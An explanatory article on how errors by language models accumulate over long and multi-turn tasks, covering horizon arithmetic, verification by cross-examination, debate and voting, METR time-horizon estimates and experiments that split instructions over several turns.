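# How Language-Model Errors Build Up over Many Turns, and How Cross-Examination Between Models Checks Them

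## Single-pass answers, long tasks and questioning between models

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next, then trained further to answer questions, hold conversations and carry out tasks. Many of its answers are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones read much like the right ones. A wrong answer in a short exchange usually does no further damage, but in a long task, such as planning a trip or repairing a program over dozens of steps, later answers depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil much of what follows. Some remedies use a second model, or the same model with different instructions, to question the first, and a judge then decides what to believe.

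### How a model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far (its context) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole text of *T* tokens is therefore a product of single-step probabilities, each conditional on everything to its left:

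$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In this procedure, the model never goes back to change a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each chosen token as irrevocable, because it becomes part of the condition for every later choice. Suppose a model begins an answer about a train journey with "The trip takes two". Whatever comes next has to continue from "two", even if the right figure is three. The model may well go on to write that it made a mistake and that the trip takes three hours, but the wrong figure stays in the context alongside the correction. A diffusion model for text instead starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over several passes, so it can change an early token late in the process. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that this requires processing the entire sequence again at every pass. Most chat models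 in wide use still write from left to right.

The model follows the same procedure in a conversation. The software joins all the messages into one sequence, with special markers to show who wrote what, and the model continues that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, presents this as the key to understanding chat models. By default, the model keeps no record between one turn (a message and the reply to it) and the next, so a developer who follows Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* sends the full history with every request, including the model's own replies. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers so that developers don't have to resend it, though the earlier text still counts as input.

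So the output of turn one is part of the input to turn two. The model has no separate record of which of its earlier statements were guesses. Anthropic notes that a developer can also put invented replies into the history under the model's name, so experimenters can easily plant a mistake and see how it affects later turns.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, write the history before reply *t* as *h*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ), where the *q*'s are inputs and the *r*'s are replies. An error in *r*₁ can affect a later reply directly, because *r*₁ is in the history. It can also affect later replies through the user's next input. For example, a user might read a wrong arrival time, plan dinner around it and ask the next question based on that plan. A test with a fixed transcript excludes this second route, since the next input is the same whatever the model replies. Because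 a context has a maximum length, software has to cut or summarise very long histories, which may remove the one early message that would have exposed the error.

### Single-pass inference and what departs from it

Single-pass inference means producing an answer in one run of generation, with no separate step that checks or revises it. A thinking model, which writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, is a borderline case because it may check its work within that single run. It can try one approach, write that it fails, and try another before the user sees anything. The hidden reasoning is still generated one token at a time, and a mistake in it can carry into the answer. Whether the reasoning stays in the context for the next turn depends on the model and the settings. OpenAI, for example, lets developers keep it for some models.

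Repeated sampling means running the model several times on the same question. Tokens are chosen partly at random, so the runs differ, and a program can keep the most common answer or use a scorer to pick the best one (best-of-*N* sampling). No run receives another's output, so the runs don't correct each other's errors.

In a separate checking step, a finished answer goes to a verifier, which may be a different model or the same one with a new prompt. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examines verifiers that read the problem and the proposed solution, write out their own reasoning and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The verifier is also a language model, so it can make the same kinds of error. Developers can combine all these methods, and a questioning protocol between two thinking models combines several of them.

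### A booking with two kinds of error

Travel booking is a convenient example because its parts constrain one another. In *Bridging Reasoning and Action*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that a hotel check-in has to come after the flight lands, and that someone travelling alone needs a room for one. The following exchange is invented.

A woman tells an assistant that she is travelling alone to Lisbon on 12 June and asks for a flight and a hotel. The assistant finds a flight that lands at 23:40 and suggests a small hotel by the river, saying its reception is open all night. The hotel's database entry gives an address, a price and the types of room, but nothing about the reception. In the second turn, she asks whether she should warn the hotel that she will be late. The assistant says she doesn't need to because the reception never closes. In the third, she asks for a summary before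 she pays, and the assistant lists the 23:40 flight and a double room for two guests.

The statement about the reception is a hallucination, meaning a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible but false statements. Some researchers prefer to use it only for statements that don't match the evidence the model was supposed to use, and to treat truth about the world as a separate question; *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews that dispute. Under the first definition, the assistant hallucinated even if the reception does happen to stay open, because nothing it had read supported the statement. According to OpenAI, such statements arise partly because the text used in early training isn't labeled true or false. A model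 can learn how brackets close from patterns in that text, but it can't work out one small hotel's hours this way because they follow no pattern.

The double room is a cross-turn inconsistency, a contradiction between what a model says in one turn and what it said or was told in an earlier one. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower notion that covers only contradictions of the model's own earlier statements, whether or not those were true. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) lists more kinds of dialogue failure, including contradiction, a changed number or value, a reversed relation ("increases" becomes "decreases") and silently forgetting a condition set earlier. The double room could count as either a changed value or a forgotten condition. A reader who saw only the summary would not notice the error.

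The second turn is in some ways the most troublesome, because it agrees with the first and turns an unsupported remark into advice that the traveller acts on. A search for contradictions within the conversation would catch the error about the room but miss the one about the reception, unless further questions led the assistant to contradict its claim about the reception.

### Who questions whom

Suppose somebody wants to test that claim about the reception before the traveller pays. The simplest method is a self-check, in which they give the claim back to the model that wrote it and ask it to look for mistakes. The model then keeps or revises the claim. Because the same model writes and checks the claim, the checker has the same gaps in what it has learned as the author.

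In cross-examination, an examiner questions the respondent, which made the claim, over several turns to find contradictions or gaps. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from the questioning of witnesses in court and called the respondent the "examinee". The examiner might ask what the reception's hours are, where they appear, and how guests get in after midnight. If the respondent now writes that late arrivals collect a key from a box because the desk shuts at ten, that answer casts doubt on the original claim. In some systems a separate judge gives the verdict, while in others the examiner does, which is why Zhao and colleagues call their examiner a judge. One model can play both parts under different prompts. This differs from a self-check because each question draws out a new statement that can conflict with the claim.

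In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer to a judge. The judge may ask questions, but nobody argues the other side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, so it may be defending an answer only because its instructions require it. They also use an "open" form in which the consultant picks its own side. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that ordinary chatbot use is much like consultancy, because a person questions a single model and decides whether to accept its answer.

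In a debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. Irving and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 so that a less capable judge could supervise more capable systems. One debater would argue that the reception is open all night and the other that it is not. In another version, one model proposes an answer and a second, the critic, assesses or attacks it. The judge can be a person or a model, and in experiments often knows less than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues also give debaters space for reasoning that the judge never sees. Unlike consultancy, debate gives one party a reason to look for faults in the other's case.

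The last arrangement is group discussion with a vote. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer is chosen. No model has a side to defend, and there is no judge. Papers often call this "debate" too. Some of the work on translation, mathematics and factual accuracy that Kenton and colleagues list under that word aims to improve the models' own answers, whereas their own work aims to help a weaker judge. Evidence about group discussion does not necessarily apply to two opponents arguing before a judge, or vice versa.

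### Is checking easier than producing an answer?

Most of these arrangements assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the working premise of best-of-*N* sampling and of much current training. The premise is plausible for several reasons. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare it with human memory, where recognising a name on a list differs from recalling it unaided. They add that a verifier chooses between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while a generator has to get a whole sequence right. A related belief in computing, still unproved, is that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly (the P versus NP question). Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an everyday example but also gives counterexamples. Checking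 the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The difficulty also depends on what the checker has to establish. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is often quick, but confirming that no flaw exists means looking everywhere, which is arguably the best reason to have an opponent who points out flaws. A model that lacks a fact, such as a hotel's hours, does not acquire it by becoming the examiner. The premise is therefore an assumption to test task by task.

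### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a false claim and a false rejection when it rejects a true one. In an invented example, an examiner sorts 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, as follows.

| | Examiner accepts | Examiner rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 70 | 10 (false rejections) | 80 |
| False claims | 5 (false acceptances) | 15 | 20 |
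| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Cohen and colleagues score an examiner by how well it catches false claims. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, which in the table is 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects, 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67 per cent. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so an examiner needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. One that rejected all 100 claims would have a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 20 per cent and an F1 of only 33 per cent. A poor examiner can more easily score well on plain accuracy. The examiner in the table judges 85 of the 100 claims correctly, but one that accepted every claim would still judge 80 correctly without catching any false ones.

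The more useful figure for the traveller is the share of accepted claims that are false. It falls from 20 per cent before the examination to 5 in 75, or just under 7 per cent, after it, though the examiner also rejects ten true claims. Precision also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. If the same examiner were given 96 true claims and 4 false ones, at the same error rates it would reject 12 true claims and 3 false ones, and its precision would drop to 20 per cent. Comparing precision between two tests therefore means little unless the mix of true and false claims is similar.

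Zhang and colleagues point out that when a claim must pass every check, each additional check is another chance to stop a false claim but also another chance to reject a true one. If each check passes half of all false claims and 95 per cent of true ones, and the checks are independent, five checks let through only about 3 per cent of false claims but reject about 23 per cent of true ones. Independence is a generous assumption when the checks are questions to a language model, because the model may repeat the same false answer each time.

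Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds. In their example, a conference organiser picks one of a schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/*J*. When an examiner with no records to consult asks a respondent about hotel receptions, nobody can calculate in advance how likely the question is to expose a false claim.

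## Mathematical models of how errors add up

Suppose a task has *t* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*ᵗ. With *p* = 0.99, that chance is about 90 per cent for 10 steps, 37 per cent for 100 and under 1 per cent for 500.

The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance falls below a chosen level *s*, usually one half. Setting the chance equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

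$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step. For *s* = 0.5, the horizon is 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps at *p* = 0.999. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can go ten times as far. A stricter level shortens the horizon a great deal. At *p* = 0.999, the chance of a clean run stays above 99 per cent for only ten steps.

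Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the formula. Accuracy gains that look negligible on a test of single questions can multiply the length of task a model can finish. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles this horizon, and raising it to 0.9975 doubles it again.

### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used the same arithmetic to reach a pessimistic conclusion. In March 2023, for a debate at New York University, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write from left to right, and here each token counts as a step. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *e* = 0.001,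 an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Thinking models routinely write thousands of tokens before a correct answer, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for them.

One assumption of the formula is that errors are independent. If half of all tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 1, and half are harder, with a step accuracy of 0.98, the average is 0.99. The formula then predicts that 50 per cent of 69-step runs succeed, but 62 per cent do. At 693 steps, it predicts one success in a thousand, but half of the runs succeed (all the easy ones). Errors that cluster in certain tasks cause fewer runs to fail than the same number spread evenly.

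The argument also assumes that step accuracy is constant. Sinha and colleagues measured it and found that it falls as a run goes on, which makes long runs worse than *p*ᵗ predicts.

The assumption that every error is fatal fits some tasks much better than others. A wrong digit in a running total makes every later total wrong, but a clumsy word in an essay usually does no damage, and most questions can be answered acceptably in many different wordings.

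The assumption of no recovery probably matters most. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step but, once off track, gets back with probability 0.2 at each step. As the task gets longer, the chance that the model is on track at the end levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, even though the chance of a run with no errors shrinks towards zero.

The accumulation of small errors seems to explain much of how models fail on rote tasks that leave little room for recovery. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt contained an explicit algorithm, and the experimenters labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. As the number of moves increased,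 accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. This counts against the view that models fail at long puzzles because their reasoning collapses.

### A limit on what one pass can carry

In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of limit. They study multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence. For example, a model might have to find the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by a novel's author. It has to identify the author, the film, the actor and then the date, from sentences scattered through a long text among many similar but irrelevant ones.

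Their analysis measures uncertainty in bits. The demand of a task, β, is the uncertainty about the answer before the model writes anything. The capacity, *C*, is the entropy of everything the model writes in one pass, including its reasoning (entropy is the standard measure of how much information a message can carry). An output cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so at least β − *C* bits remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the remaining uncertainty with the lowest possible error rate. Together they give

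$$h(\mathrm{Acc})+(1-\mathrm{Acc})\log(|\mathcal{A}|-1)\;\geq\;\beta-C$$

where Acc is the accuracy, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers and *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is never more than one bit. If all the answers are about equally likely, accuracy can be at most (*C* + 1)/β, or 100 per cent where that ratio is above one. With a capacity of 200 bits, perfect accuracy is possible up to a demand of 201 bits, and the ceiling is 50 per cent at 402. Wan and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff", though it is more of a bend, since the ceiling is still 91 per cent when demand is a tenth above the threshold.

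The theorem is harder to apply to real questions than it looks.

In a well-made test, the text determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains once the question and the text are given. β is then zero, and the bound excludes nothing. In practice, β has to stand for the difficulty of finding the answer. Wan and colleagues assume a formula in which β grows in proportion to the length of the text and is multiplied by a fixed factor for every extra hop. They fitted the formula's parameters to the scores separately for each prompting method, so the close fit they report is only modest evidence for the theory.

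Even when every hop is within capacity, errors accumulate along the chain. If *K* intermediate facts and a final answer are each right with probability 1 − ε, the chain is right with probability (1 − ε)ᴷ⁺¹, the same form as *p*ᵗ. A chain of four hops, each right 95 per cent of the time, is right about 81 per cent of the time.

Their multi-call method, InfoQA, asks the model for one fact at a time. After each call, the software discards the reasoning, writes the new fact into the question and sends the shortened question back with the text. In tests of the model Qwen3-14B on questions of two to four hops, InfoQA had an average F1 of 0.86. In question answering, F1 usually measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Writing out the reasoning in one pass scored 0.73, and a majority vote over five such passes scored 0.75. Having the model comment on its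 own answer once and then revise it scored 0.57. InfoQA's advantage was largest on long chains in long texts. With four hops and 8,000 tokens, it scored 0.69, against 0.17 for written-out reasoning, but its score fell to 0.30 at 10,000 tokens.

Splitting the question raises the accuracy of each step, but InfoQA doesn't check a fact before writing it into the next question. Many of the remaining failures came from the rewriting, which sometimes dropped a condition such as a date, so later calls followed a plausible but wrong path.

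### What a checker does to the exponent

A checker can lower the error rate at each turn. Without a checker, a hypothetical task of 30 turns with a 5 per cent chance of error in each succeeds with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. If a checker catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors before the next turn, the error rate falls to 1 per cent and the probability of success rises to 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent.

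False rejections reduce this gain, because a model may replace a right answer with a wrong one when the checker rejects it. The table shows the effect if the same checker also causes some right turns to become wrong.

| Checker | Error rate per turn | Success over 30 turns | Horizon at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 21% | 14 turns |
| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils no right turns | 1% | 74% | 69 turns |
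| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 2% of right turns | 2.9% | 41% | 24 turns |
| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 5% of right turns | 5.75% | 17% | 12 turns |

A checker that fixes four in five errors still makes the task less likely to succeed if it turns more than about 4.2 per cent of right turns into wrong ones, because right turns are much more common than wrong ones.

A false rejection takes extra calls even when the model ends up keeping its right answer. If the checker rejects 10 per cent of right turns, a 30-turn task has about three false rejections to roughly one justified one. If each rejection stops the task and brings in a person, even a run with no errors has only a 4 per cent chance of finishing without a false alarm. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high if the checker shares the respondent's mistaken beliefs.

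### A million steps without an error

A checker of fixed quality multiplies the horizon by a constant (about five in the example), but success still falls exponentially with task length. To keep success steady, the checking has to become more reliable as tasks get longer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, achieved this by voting on every step of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

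Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model without hidden reasoning, covered a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The software kept sampling replies until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

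$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.999, roughly the accuracy Meyerson and colleagues measured, and one reply per move, the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises it to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. They used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of replies grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

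Voting works this well because each vote concerns one small decision. If each call covers many moves, two replies seldom agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. That may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on totals that each took many steps to compute.

The formula also holds only if errors are independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted replies. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded malformed replies and those longer than 750 tokens, both of which tended to come with confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. If the right answer has a probability below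 one half, voting lowers its chance of being chosen. At *p* = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes cuts that chance to 23 per cent.

This is checking by repetition, with no examiner and no questions. It also depends on features of the puzzle. The model had the strategy from the start, and the position of the disks summarizes everything that matters for the next move, so each call could do without the history. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of isolation as one of its baselines and describes it as eliminating the build-up of errors through the context. A complete summary is much harder to write at each step of a conversation with a traveller or a long repair to a program.

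### Success rates measured in human time

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to an agent's results on many tasks predicts that the agent (a model working with tools) will succeed half the time.

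Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work if it has not already failed. Its chance of completing a task is then *p*ᵗ, where *p* is its chance of getting through one minute and *t* is the task's length in minutes. The 50 per cent time horizon is therefore a half-life, and an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a task has a 25 per cent chance of completing one twice as long. The model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed,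 and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Time horizons have since grown enormously. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Whether or not LeCun's formula is right, a fixed error rate per token has not kept these models to short tasks. The gains are clearest where a program can check the result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

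The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an earlier METR estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

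### What a success curve cannot show

Ord has since abandoned the assumption of constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepts an analysis that fits the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale and *k* (unrelated to the voting lead) sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1 and falls over time if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters most when a task requires high reliability. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, the 99 per cent horizon is about 1.7 minutes under constant hazard and about six seconds with *k* = 0.6. Few tests are short enough to show which model is right.

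A curve of this kind can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, because the long tasks that an agent completes may simply be the easy ones, as in the example above. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual type of curve, however precisely measured, is compatible with a hazard that rises within every task. METR's data show how much tasks differ. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2 per cent of them.

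Zhao used such repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. No model showed clear evidence of a declining hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's older data set, the evidence was against a constant or declining hazard, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, and these data cannot test that assumption. Without it, the result could just mean that a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it.

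Human completion time may not be an even scale of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of dividing the task into steps. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). The 80 per cent horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. This ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet at least as well as constant hazard does, though the rating model involves no accumulation of errors.

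A success curve therefore cannot show whether an agent failed because an early mistake spread, because it made a new mistake later, or because it was never able to do the task. A checker would help differently in each case. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so the steps cannot be separated as they can in the Towers of Hanoi. Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

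## Experiments that spread one task over several turns

An experimenter can measure how a multi-turn conversation affects a model's performance by keeping the task the same and changing only how the information arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took questions from existing tests and gave each one to a model both complete in one message and in pieces over several turns. The right answer is the same both times, so a difference in scores cannot come from the difficulty of the question.

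### Cutting an instruction into shards

Laban and colleagues used a language model to split each instruction into separate units of information, called shards, and to rewrite each shard as something a person might type in a chat. The first shard gave the general aim, and each of the others added one detail. To check that no information was lost, they used software to join the shards and give them to a model in one message. They rejected any instruction on which the model then scored below 80 per cent of its score on the original, and they read and edited the remaining sets of shards by hand.

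Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation, so it can supply a detail if the assistant asks for it. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. The software scores each complete answer the assistant gives. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out, and only the best answer counts, so the assistant gets several chances.

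The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each task and tested 15 models. They ran each instruction ten times per model in each of the three main conversation types, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. They tested two further types, Snowball and Recap, on only two models. The table gives those two models' average scores on the four tasks that have a definite right answer.

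| Type | What the assistant receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concat | All the shards as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | One new shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Snowball | One new shard per turn, plus a repeat of all earlier shards | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then a last message restating every shard | 76.6 | 66.5 |

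### How much the scores fell

Laban and colleagues give their main result as a fall from about 90 per cent in a single message to 65 per cent over several turns. The 90 per cent figure fits strong models on tasks with a definite right answer, but captions and summaries scored far lower even in a single message. The average score across all models and tasks fell from about 67 to about 40, which agrees with their other headline figure, a relative loss of 39 per cent. All 15 models did worse, including the thinking models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

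In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the information was split over two turns, and splitting it over as many as eight made little further difference. These instructions were more complex than most, so splitting a simple request in two may do less harm.

For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compute three numbers from the scores of the ten runs. Average performance is their mean. Aptitude is their 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs:

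$$U = \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile}$$

Aptitude was about 15 per cent lower in sharded conversations than in full ones, and unreliability was 112 per cent higher. In sharded conversations, good and bad runs on the same instruction were typically 50 points apart. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep the ability to solve the task but become less consistent. On pass-or-fail tasks, though, the way these quantities are measured favours that conclusion. If a model's chance of success on every instruction drops from 95 to 60 per cent, its good runs still score 100, so nearly all of the loss counts as unreliability.

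Unreliability in sharded conversations was still around 30 points even with the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens) at zero for both the assistant and the simulated user. Small variations remain at that setting, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Andrew's pastries

In one of the maths conversations, the assistant, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, keeps an early assumption even after getting information that should have replaced it. The simulated user first asks for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. The assistant invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and works out calories for each instead of asking which pastries the user means.

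In the second turn, the user says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The assistant adds these to its list as a fifth type, "Type E", with an invented figure of 85 calories each. The 300 mini blueberry muffins in the third turn become "Type F". In the fourth turn, the user says that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and the assistant applies this to the croissant and the mille-feuille, which it had made up.

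The last two shards give the calories in a normal cinnamon roll (600) and a normal muffin (450). The assistant correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and, a turn later, 45,000 for the muffins. The correct answer is the sum, 85,000, but the assistant is still working through its list one type at a time and gives 45,000 as its final answer. By then it has dropped its invented calorie figures for the rolls and muffins, but it still follows the list that began with the invented pastries and no longer addresses the request for a total. An examiner who asked after the first reply where the croissant came from would have exposed the mistake before anything depended on it.

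### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues propose four causes based on their simulation logs. The most important for this example is answering too early. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the assistant made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and instructions that lead to an early guess may also be harder in other ways.

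They also found that models build on their own failed attempts instead of starting again. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final answers were 20 to 300 per cent longer than answers to the same instructions given in a single message. Even the programs that worked were 27 per cent longer.

In the summary task, models made less use of documents from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, documents from the latest turn received 20 per cent of citations, while those from the second and third turns received only 8 per cent each.

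The last proposed cause is wordiness, because a long reply has more room for assumptions. When Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, those with the shortest replies scored 41 on average and those with the longest scored 36. The difference is small, and the function-calling task showed the opposite pattern. Wordiness may help explain why the thinking models did no better than the others, since their replies were a third longer.

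Repeating the user's information recovered only part of GPT-4o's loss, about half with Recap and less than a fifth with Snowball. Recap is also unrealistic, because the software has to know which message will be the last. Telling the assistant in its instructions that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask questions, raised GPT-4o's average by only one point.

### Whether newer models do better

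Newer models still do worse when a task is spread over several turns, but the drop is smaller. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six tasks on newer models in September. On a scale of 0 to 100, sharding lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 by 16.4 points. These losses are 29 and 15 per cent smaller than the 19.3 points lost by the much older GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o is fair because all three figures come from the same study, but they are not comparable with those of Laban and colleagues, partly because Li, Li and colleagues score only the final answer instead of the best one.

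Sharding doesn't cover users who change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) take a question from an existing test as the user's final request and invent earlier turns that lead up to it. The user may reveal a new detail, revise an old one (a restaurant in New York, then one in Brooklyn) or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Because the last request is the original question, the original answer key still applies. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent when each kind of change happened twice, either alone or combined with the others.

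| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three (six changes) | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 scored three points lower in maths when it received the information gradually, with no other change. GPT-4.1 had lost 21 points when Laban and colleagues sharded problems from the same maths collection, although their conversations usually had more shards. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the software column covers only 50 tasks and a six-point difference there is three tasks. The 19-point drop in search is harder to attribute to chance, but oddly, accuracy rose again when revisions and task switches were added. Switching tasks lowered accuracy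 most consistently in maths and database queries.

Among the other models, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair with six changes. Tack and colleagues found that agents such as GPT-5.1 had used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files, so a zero does not mean that the model could not have repaired the program.

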